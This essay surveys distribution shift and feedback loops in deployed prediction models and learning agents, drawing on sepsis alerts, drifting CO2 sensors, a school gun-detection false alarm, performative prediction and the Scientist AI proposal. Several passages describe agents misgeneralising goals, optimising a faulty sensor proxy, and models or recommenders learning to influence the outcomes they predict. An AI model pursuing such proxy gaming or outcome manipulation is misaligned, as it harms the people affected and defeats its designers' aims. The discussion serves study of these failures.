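Ostermayer and colleagues found something similar in two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model flagged 14.7% of cases within the recommended six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes. They suspect the racial make-up of their patients explains part of the poor result, but they don't report accuracy by race, and sepsis rates did not differ significantly between racial groups. They also point out that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, so part of the gap may come from the change in definition.

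#### The arrival of COVID-19

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in many hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were.

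Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. With the same 953 alerts and fewer patients, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts. These may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy. The study is good evidence that the inputs shifted and that staff had more alerts to handle, but not that the model got worse.

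#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
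|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, so the new one is better, but it still can't give reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

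MetroHealth has the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis is less common at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon and nothing else changed, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct.

The scores in the third row are a practical problem, because Michigan would miss more than 40% of cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. But they are weaker evidence of distribution shift than they seem, because each system had tuned its own copy of the model, and tuning can change the scale of the scores.

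*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 using one score per hospitalisation. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a prediction gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every correct one.

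The first method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis and ignores any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with sepsis, which left less time for false alarms. The hourly figure is more relevant to an agent that acts on every prediction, since each false alarm could lead to a wrong action.

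### Sensors that drift

A simple description of sensor drift is

$$x_t = a_t z_t + b_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the true concentration and $x_t$ the reading. A perfect sensor has $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$. As a sensor ages, both numbers wander, and an agent that sees only $x_t$ can't tell whether the air changed or the sensor did. It needs a reference, such as a bottle of gas with a known concentration.

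Alexander Vergara and colleagues at the University of California San Diego exposed 16 chemical sensors to six gases over 36 months, and their 13,910 measurements are a widely used record of drift. A classifier trained on the earliest measurements makes many more mistakes on later ones, although they cover the same six gases. This is fairly clean laboratory evidence, but the mix of gases also varied over time, so not all of the lost accuracy comes from the sensors.

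#### A sensor that recalibrates itself

Many cheap carbon dioxide sensors try to correct their own drift. They assume that the lowest level they meet over a period of a week or two is outdoor air, at about 400 ppm, and shift their readings to match. If the true minimum is $m$, a simple version of this correction gives

$$x = z - (m - 400).$$

The following figures are derived from this formula rather than measured. When the true minimum is 650 ppm, the sensor reads 250 too low.

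Whether this happens depends on the building. Suppose the air is at 1,000 ppm when people leave at six in the evening, the fans stop, and leaks replace the air once every 15 hours. With outdoor air at 420 ppm, the level at eight the next morning is

$$420 + 580\,e^{-14/15} \approx 648.$$

An ordinary office is empty at weekends, so by Monday morning the level would fall to about 429, close enough for the correction to work. It would never fall that far in a building with the same routine seven days a week, or in a hospital ward that always has patients.

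The ventilation agent's reward in the earlier tampering example did not penalize readings up to 800 ppm. With this error, the agent could let the air reach 1,050 ppm without penalty. The result is much like blowing fresh air at the sensor, except that the agent has not tampered with the sensor and has no way to detect the error.

The problem would not show up in the AUROC, because subtracting 250 from every reading leaves their order unchanged. Stale air still gets a higher reading than fresh air, and only the threshold is wrong.

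#### Errors that depend on the person

A sensor's accuracy can also vary between people. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a finding that these devices miss low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that takes these readings as input could therefore perform worse when it moves to a hospital with different patients, even if every device works as before.

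### A false gun alert

It can be hard to establish why a model that uses cameras failed. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for guns, raised an alert about a student who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Safety staff looked at the images and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The principal missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer 11 minutes later. Four students allege in a lawsuit that police then ordered them to their knees at gunpoint and handcuffed them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*.

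The state's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not just to the bag. The Banner reported that a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag, among other factors. Unusual poses and evening light could both be examples of distribution shift, but confirming that would require comparing them with the images Omnilert trained on, and neither explanation includes that comparison.

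The rarity of real guns may be enough to explain the false alarms, because even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Omnilert's own staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they passed on to the district required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same alerts, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required a call. Some of the other flags were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look, so not all of them were mistakes.

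The AI Incident Database lists another alert in the same district less than three weeks later, at Parkville High School, where officers searched the building and found no weapon. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing Omnilert. The student alleges, though no court has established, that the software failed to detect the gun and that the company had not properly disclosed limits related to lighting, distance and camera placement.

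### Which failures carry over to learning agents

None of these models is an agent that learns from its own sensor stream, so their failures are evidence about such agents only by analogy. Three questions help to judge how good the analogy is: what caused the failure, whether a learning agent would face the same cause, and whether further learning would remove the problem, leave it in place or make it worse. The answers below are inferred from the causes, not from experiments.

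| Failure | Cause | Present in a learning agent? | Effect of further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model fails before doctors act | Inputs reveal what people already suspect | Yes, if the stream records people's reactions | Keeps it if the agent only predicts; may remove it if late action costs reward |
| Thresholds differ between hospitals | Different patients and locally tuned models | Yes, if the agent moves or its surroundings change | Removes it if the agent finds out what happened |
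| Alerts surge with COVID-19 | New disease and sicker patients | Yes | May remove it, but only after a period of errors |
| False gun alerts | Very rare outcome | Yes | Mostly keeps it, because true examples are so scarce |
| Gas sensors drift | Ageing hardware | Yes | Removes it only with a trustworthy reference |
| Carbon dioxide sensor reads too low | False assumption inside the sensor | Yes | Keeps it or makes it worse |

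An agent in the office building can depend on occupants the way the sepsis model depends on doctors. People open windows when a room gets stuffy, and the duct reading falls. An agent trained to predict complaints might learn that open windows are an excellent sign of stale air. The sign is accurate, but it appears after people have already dealt with the problem, and more data would only confirm the pattern. An agent that loses reward for every minute of stale air has an incentive to find earlier signs.

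In the Kenwood case, the model raised a false alert, and police arrived because a principal overlooked the message cancelling it. The inspector general found that users could miss the cancellation if they enlarged the image on a phone. A better model would have prevented the original alert, though a learning agent would also have to deal with the rarity of guns. Further learning by the model would not fix how the district relayed cancelled alerts.

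Sensor drift matters most when the agent's reward comes from the same faulty sensor, because the agent then learns to do well according to the wrong reading. The self-calibrating sensor could make this worse. A low reading leads the agent to ventilate less, which can raise the building's minimum from 650 to, say, 700 ppm. The sensor then subtracts 300 ppm instead of 250, and the agent ventilates even less.

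### When shift leads to the wrong goal

In most of the failures above, the model was not competent enough to predict as well as its users needed. A predictor has no goal, so these cases can't be examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable but pursues the wrong goal.

The standard demonstration is a 2022 simulation in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right, often passing the coin. It had learned to value the end of the level, which in training worked as well as valuing the coin. This isn't reward hacking, because the reward was correct throughout.

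Suppose a ventilation agent's reward is based on carbon dioxide meters in every room. The agent can see both these meters and a sensor in the air duct, and in training their readings always rise and fall together. Builders then reroute a meeting room's air so that it no longer reaches the duct, and carbon dioxide in the room rises to 1,800 ppm.

| Agent | Duct reading | Meeting room | Behaviour |
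|---|---|---|---|
| Wants fresh rooms and understands the new layout | Low | Fresh | Opens the right damper |
| Wants fresh rooms but misjudges the new layout | Varies | Stale | Tries several dampers without success |
| Wants a low duct reading | Low | Stale | Leaves the damper shut and saves energy |

The second agent is incompetent, and the third has misgeneralised its goal. The third has all the information it needs, since the meter in the meeting room shows 1,800, and it can open the damper, but the goal it learned gives it no reason to.

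Distribution shift is likely to cause incompetence when it breaks something the agent relies on to predict or control its surroundings. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent's skills survive the change, that two quantities correlated in training stop being correlated, and that the agent has learned to value the wrong one. The same change, such as a renovation, can therefore produce either failure, depending on what the agent learned.

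To tell an incompetent agent from a misguided one, engineers can check whether the agent still achieves something consistently. An incompetent agent tends to do badly by any measure, so it is easier to notice. The misguided agent keeps the duct reading low and the energy bill small, so someone who watches only those two numbers would think it was doing well.

A sensor stream could make goal misgeneralisation harder to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became less common when the coin was placed randomly in some of the training levels. Game designers can move a coin by changing a line of code, but the ventilation designers would have to separate the two quantities physically, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide in the empty meeting room with its damper shut. They would first have to suspect that the agent might confuse the duct with the rooms.

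## Passive data once the system's outputs have effects

An agent trained on a year of accurate building logs can still be wrong about what its own actions would do. A model retrained on later logs can also learn incorrect relationships, because those logs include the effects of its own outputs.

### Why watching does not show what an action would do

Suppose a caretaker used to run the office building's ventilation by hand, and usually opened the meeting room's damper when a meeting began. An invented log of 200 hours, with carbon dioxide measured in the room, might look like this:

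| | Damper open | Damper shut |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 90 hours at 1,000 ppm | 10 hours at 1,600 ppm |
| No meeting | 10 hours at 500 ppm | 90 hours at 600 ppm |

The air averaged 950 ppm with the damper open and 700 ppm with it shut. A model that learned only this association would wrongly predict staler air after opening the damper. Opening it lowers the level by 600 ppm during a meeting and by 100 ppm at other times. If the caretaker had left it open for all 200 hours, the average would have been 750 ppm, compared with 1,100 ppm if it had stayed shut.

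Let $a$ be the damper setting, $y$ the carbon dioxide level and $z$ whether there is a meeting. The log gives the first of these quantities, and an agent choosing a setting needs the second:

$$p(y \mid a) = \sum_z p(y \mid a, z)\, p(z \mid a), \qquad p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(y \mid a, z)\, p(z).$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that somebody sets the damper to $a$ whatever else is going on. The caretaker's habits affect the first formula through $p(z \mid a)$, because an open damper usually meant a meeting. The second formula removes their influence, but it requires a log that records meetings and includes some hours of every combination of damper setting and meeting status. If nothing in the log shows when the meetings were, more hours of data won't help.

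*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical example that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. A model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients. In the records they did have lower risk, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of the model's rating would have removed the reason for their low risk. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those records would have reflected the same aggressive treatment.

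Models that imitate people can make a related mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well. On the road, the light comes on only once the model has braked, so nothing prompts the model to start braking. A model that couldn't see the dashboard would drive better despite having less information.

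A model can learn the same shortcut whenever its input includes its previous action, and faster sampling makes the shortcut more accurate. If the caretaker moves the damper four times a day, a model that always repeats the last setting, and so never moves the damper, is right 97% of the time at ten-minute intervals and 99.995% at one-second intervals.

Researchers disagree about what causes the braking problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes it to distribution shift caused by feedback rather than to confusion about cause and effect. An imitator's actions affect its later inputs, so a robot that begins to brake receives a history of braking as input and keeps braking. The paper proposes measuring this shift and correcting for it, while the 2019 paper proposes training the model to learn which inputs cause the driver's actions.

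Neither approach has solved the problem, which remains a hazard for robots that learn by imitation, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026). For instance, some policies base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each variant of the problem has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another variant. The general remedy is to let the robot act and ask an expert what it should do in the situations it reaches, but this takes a lot of the expert's time and the data collection is no longer passive.

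### When passive training does teach useful experiments

Passive data can contain experiments that someone else carried out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert. The expert worked with five variables whose effects on one another differed in each episode. It first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

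In the training data, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. The agent was then tested on new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. It ran experiments, discovered the link and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than rules based on correlation did. The agent had learned a procedure for finding causes, so it didn't need to have seen each cause in training. It still had to act during the test, because watching the new system wasn't enough.

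In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered, the agent learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen. In a harder task, the agent saw images of objects and had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned much less readily without written explanations of the experiments. A language model with 70 billion parameters could also generalise from four examples to a feature that was not the right answer in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

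These were small, simulated worlds with few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect agents that also train on their own actions to be more reliable.

For a sensor stream, the result suggests checking who or what chose the recorded actions. If a caretaker opens the damper only for meetings, the log contains few useful comparisons. If engineers have the old controller open it at random for a few minutes each hour, the log contains thousands of small experiments, even though the agent chose none of them. But a raw log lacks the explanations that made the harder tasks learnable.

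### How a successful alert comes to look wrong

A predictor's outputs can change events even though it takes no actions. For example, a hospital ward might have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, which prevents 60 deteriorations. The ward's records then show 40 deteriorations, 20 among the flagged patients and 20 among the others.

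| | Without extra treatment | In the records after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that look correct | 80 of 150 (53%) | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| Deteriorations flagged (sensitivity) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Stable patients not flagged (specificity) | 830 of 900 (92%) | 830 of 960 (86%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay stable | 830 of 850 (98%) | 830 of 850 (98%) |

The model is exactly as good as before, but it looks worse on most measures, and more effective treatment makes it look worse still. Only the last row is unaffected, because doctors didn't change the treatment of patients without a flag.

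Retraining on these records can turn the apparent decline into a real one. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the flagged patients, and the ward flags any group whose risk is at least 20%. The new records show a 13% risk for this group, so the retrained model stops flagging it. Doctors stop the extra treatment, and deteriorations rise from 40 back to 100. The following year's records show a 53% risk, and the model flags the group again. If the hospital retrains only on the latest year, the model will keep alternating in this way indefinitely. If it pools all past years, the model will stop flagging the group less often, but with these numbers it would still do so about one year in six.

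Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. The loop is self-defeating because the prediction prompts people to prevent the predicted outcome. This is often desirable, as when a collision warning leads a driver to avoid the collision.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a self-fulfilling loop, using an invented example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, these patients die, and a retrained model puts the chance at zero. ECMO may have improved enough to save some patients like them, but the hospital's records can't show this because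 none of these patients receives it.

This loop is harder to notice than the one on the ward because the model appears to become more accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful model can therefore have good accuracy.

### What repeated retraining converges to

Economists were already discussing forecasts that affect their own outcomes in 1928, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave machine learning a general theory of them in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using the model changes the data it predicts. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data once the model is in use, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ its error on a data point $z$. Each round of retraining picks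 the model that would have done best on the data the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own deployment returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data that results from its own deployment. A stable model and an optimal model can differ. Both are defined by prediction error, so neither has to be good for the people affected.

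Retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions, set out in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The error must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$. Its gradient must change smoothly, at a rate of at most $\beta$. And a change in the model must shift the data by at most $\epsilon$ times the size of that change, where

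$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

To see what this means, suppose a model outputs a single number, the predicted risk $\theta$ for one group of patients, and engineers train it to minimise half the squared error. Then $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1. If the real risk without any prediction is 60%, and staff respond to a predicted risk by giving more care, retraining follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.6 - k\,\theta_t,$$

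where $k$ measures the strength of the response. In a self-fulfilling case, where a bad prognosis leads staff to give less care, the rule might instead be $\theta_{t+1} = 0.3 + 0.5\,\theta_t$.

| Predicted risk | More care, $k = 0.5$ | More care, $k = 1$ | Less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 0% | 45% |
| Third | 45% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 0% | 56.3% |
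| Eventually | 40% | Never settles | 60% |

Here $\epsilon$ equals the strength of the response, so the theorem covers the first and last cases but not the middle one. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting one half would be best.

In the last column, retraining works as the theorem guarantees, and the predicted risk settles at 60%, which matches the actual risk. But that risk is twice what it would have been if staff had ignored the model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them, but adds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

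Several changes make retraining more stable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining can converge in more cases when developers keep data from earlier rounds. In the middle column, averaging the original 60% risk with the 0% seen under the first model gives 30%, which is already the stable prediction. Developers can also accumulate several updates before releasing a model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) cites findings that learning can be more stable when updates and the shifts they cause happen on different timescales.

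These guarantees don't extend to most agents that would learn from a sensor stream. The error of a deep neural network isn't convex in its parameters, and a rule such as the ward's 20% threshold makes the data change abruptly when the prediction changes slightly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that retraining can diverge if any of the three conditions fails, and that the original analysis doesn't cover strong effects, which one would expect from an agent whose job is to control its surroundings.

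Models can also affect their training data by labelling it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose labels end up in the next training set. If each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the model, and training adds a bias of at most $\delta$ at a time, the total added bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m + k}{m}\,\delta.$$

With one human label in ten, the bias can grow to at most ten times $\delta$. This bound is reassuring for a gun detector that helps label its own footage, provided people keep checking some of it. The proof assumes that the model affects only the labels, not what the camera records, which isn't true of an agent that moves things.

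### Simulated hospitals

How much damage such loops do in real hospitals is unclear, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patients without the model. The best estimates come from simulations that start from real records.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model's predictions. They varied how often the doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked, then measured specificity with each model set to catch 90% of cases.

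| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model of mortality once after use | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Training a model of mortality after hospitals had used a model of kidney injury | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The ward example suggests why retraining has this effect. Patients who looked very ill now appear in the records as survivors, so looking ill becomes a weaker sign that a patient will die. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the model has to flag many more people who would have lived.

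The second row matters for sensor streams because a building or hospital rarely has only one model. The designers of a new model can unknowingly train it on data that an older model has affected. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they advise tracking which patients a prediction has affected. They simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tables of hospital data, and real hospitals seldom know in advance how closely doctors will follow a model.

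Measurements can be misleading even without retraining. In another simulation, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*) added treatments that prevented some of the outcomes the model predicted. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the share of alerts that looked correct was about 65% too low. For the ward, with 15% of patients treated, the corresponding figures are 38% and 75%.

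Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction. Let $D$ be deterioration, $A$ an alert, and $E$ the change that the model has caused in the overall rate of deterioration. On the ward, $E$ is −0.06, because treatment prevented 60 cases in 1,000. The true share of correct alerts is then

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{E}{P(A)} = \frac{20}{150} + \frac{0.06}{0.15} \approx 0.53,$$

and the true sensitivity is

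$$1 - \frac{P(D \text{ and no } A)}{P(D) - E} = 1 - \frac{0.02}{0.04 + 0.06} = 0.8.$$

Both match the figures for the ward without extra treatment. But the ward's records don't contain $E$, so the hospital has to estimate it from how well the treatment works. This estimate assumes that the hospital has recorded everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which no test can confirm. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, whereas a model that reads a sensor stream makes a new prediction every few minutes.

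### Predicting what would happen under each treatment

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) lists biased feedback after deployment among the unsolved problems of updating clinical models. Balcarcel and colleagues review four responses to the problem and conclude that none suits every situation.

Hospitals could measure whether the model helps patients by running randomised trials in which some units use it and others don't. This is more useful than knowing whether its predictions came true. But trials can take years, by which time the patients and the treatments may have changed. Withholding alerts from random patients within a unit would give a continuous measurement, though Ansari and colleagues note that withholding them becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on them.

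Prediction under intervention deals with the cause of the problem more directly. Instead of one risk, the model estimates the risk under each available treatment:

$$p(y \mid x, do(\text{treat})) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid x, do(\text{don't treat})).$$

On the ward, these would be 13% and 53% for the flagged group. A retrained model could then attribute the group's good results to the treatment and keep flagging the group. In the ECMO example, such a model would show whether the machine helps transplant patients, which matters more than how ill they are.

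Adding "treated" as another input isn't enough for this. Doctors treat the patients they're most worried about, so a model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger, just as an open damper was a sign of stale air. The estimates therefore require either randomised data or records of everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

The remedy can also run out of new data. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the new records contain no untreated flagged patients, and the estimate of 53% comes entirely from records made before the model was introduced. That estimate becomes outdated as treatments and patients change, and the hospital can't update it without leaving some flagged patients untreated. A ventilation agent can collect the equivalent data more easily, because it can leave a damper shut for ten minutes without endangering anyone.

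The other two responses are to keep updating the model with new data, or to ignore the effects of treatment and hope the feedback loop is weak. Balcarcel and colleagues consider ignoring the effects the least desirable response. Updating helps a model keep pace with changes in medicine, but they warn that frequent updates can introduce new biases, and there is little evidence about how to update well.

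### Whether a system that only predicts is safe

A predictor collects no reward and takes no actions, so it might seem to avoid most alignment problems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues build on this idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes Scientist AI, a safer system that explains observations with causal theories and answers questions with probabilities. It has no goals of its own and can advise people or check the plans of a less trustworthy agent.

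Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most developed argument for it, which in outline is as follows:

1. AI systems acquire unwanted goals mainly by imitating people or from training that rewards outputs for their effects.
2. Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset that distinguishes facts from people's claims, and its training never scores a predictor by what happens after somebody uses it.
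3. Causing a serious, hard-to-achieve harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and very few predictors at any given level of accuracy give such answers.
4. Without a signal that favours those predictors, training is unlikely to make them much more common.

So training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The probability is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the real ones directly. The bound is proven, but the argument that $C \times R$ is small is informal, and nobody has yet built the full system.

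#### How selection can reward influence

The second premise excludes more than it may seem to. Suppose a model forecasts each morning how likely people are to use a meeting room, and the caretaker uses the forecast to decide whether to ventilate it. If the forecast is below 50%, the caretaker leaves the damper shut, the room gets stuffy and people use it on only 10% of days. If the forecast is higher, the caretaker opens the damper, the room stays fresh and people use it on 80% of days. A forecast of 10% and a forecast of 80% would therefore both be accurate if the caretaker acted on them.

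The expected squared error of an accurate forecast $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.09 for the first and 0.16 for the second. If a company tried both models in similar buildings and kept the one with the lower error, it would keep the model that empties the room. The selection would favour the model whose influence made its task easier, even though neither model was trying to influence anyone.

Krueger and colleagues tested this effect in very simple simulations. In one, a model predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so its best prediction without influencing them is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a model that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 2 per step, and a model that exploits its influence can reduce this to about 1.25.

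Models trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't learn the trick, because it raises the error on the current prediction and helps only at the next step, which the gradient doesn't take into account. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive. They also tried adding population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Models then often did learn the trick, because those that happened to use it scored better and were copied.

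Reinforcement learning could reveal such an incentive without any selection among models. In a second test, an agent meant to maximize only its immediate reward could give up some of that reward to increase its next one. Q-learning, a standard method, was set to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs the agent still made this trade 80–90% of the time. Its previous action was usually the same as its current one, so it credited the current action with the previous action's benefits.

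Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions change what readers like and which readers stay. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made it change readers faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it shows only that the training method can strengthen them. As a remedy, they moved models between copies of the environment so that no model benefited from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the simple tests but didn't work for the recommender.

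#### What Scientist AI's rules prevent

Bengio and colleagues anticipate this objection. Their rules forbid developers from using a predictor's errors after deployment either to train it or to choose between versions of it. Krueger and colleagues' results are a good argument for this strict rule, because they show that selection can undo the protection ordinary training provides.

When several forecasts would each come true, as with the meeting room, Scientist AI also doesn't leave the choice to the predictor. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a forecast $q$, and the surrounding software looks for values that satisfy

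$$q = Q(\text{room in use} \mid do(\text{announce } q)).$$

It then chooses between 10% and 80% by a rule that people wrote and can inspect, such as preferring the outcome with less predicted harm. The system still influences the outcome, but people have deliberately chosen how.

The rules don't allow a predictor to update itself on each new reading from a sensor stream, because it would then be learning from the consequences of its own forecasts. Under Scientist AI, new readings have to wait for a later training run with a larger fixed dataset, and the predictor stays frozen until then.

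A series of such runs can still form a feedback loop, even if no run rewards this outcome. If the first predictor outputs 10% every day, the next dataset records a room that people rarely use, and the second predictor may well output 10% again. The later training run could reveal the effect if its data included the first predictor's announced predictions, which is similar to what Vaid and colleagues advise hospitals to do. The data would also need to include days with different predictions for comparison. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the data.

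The argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by the data themselves, which matter for sensors, because it compares the trained predictor with an ideal reasoner that has the same data. Scientist AI records direct measurements as facts, but people's statements only as claims. If a carbon dioxide sensor reads 250 ppm too low, even an ideal reasoner could underestimate the level in every room. It would be safer to record only that the sensor reported a certain value, and let the predictor estimate how far to trust it.

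Scientist AI's built-in safety check is also a problem on the ward. The check withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk of withholding it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that other cases need separate analysis. A sepsis alert is such a case, because a patient may die without it.

A safe predictor doesn't make the system around it safe. If a ventilation controller uses the predictor to find the damper setting that will give the lowest duct reading, and then applies that setting, the whole system is an agent optimizing the same badly chosen proxy as before. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover agents built on the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with controls on the whole system.

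### Which feedback failures carry over to learning agents

The questions used for the monitoring models apply here too, and the answers are again inferences from the causes.

| Failure | Cause | Present in a learning agent? | Effect of further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients rated low-risk | Past treatment improved their results | Yes, if it starts from logs of other people's decisions | Removes it if the agent can safely try other actions |
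| Imitator brakes only when already braking | Its own last action predicts the next | Yes, if it starts by imitation | Keeps it if the agent only imitates; may remove it if late braking costs reward |
| Good alerts look wrong | Treatment prevents the predicted outcome | Yes, if people act on its predictions | Makes it worse unless the data show who was treated |
| Transplant patients never get ECMO | The prediction prevents the evidence against it | Yes | Keeps it or makes it worse unless the agent tries the alternative |
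| Selection favours the empty meeting room | Developers compare models by results after use | Yes | Makes it worse |

In the first row, an agent has an advantage over a predictor because it can act. By opening the damper at different times, it will soon learn that this freshens the air, whatever pattern appears in the caretaker's log. In the last row, acting makes things worse. A reinforcement learning agent is trained to change its own future inputs, so the incentive that Krueger and colleagues found hidden in predictors is explicit. An agent rewarded for low carbon dioxide and low energy use would earn a high reward in a building that people avoid.

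The fourth row depends on how the agent explores. Suppose it has learned that the meeting room is usually empty and keeps the damper shut to save energy. It opens the damper for one day as an experiment, but nobody comes because nobody has heard that the room is fresh. The experiment seems to confirm that ventilating the room is a waste. If people need two weeks of good air before they book the room again, even a hundred one-day trials could lead to the same wrong conclusion.

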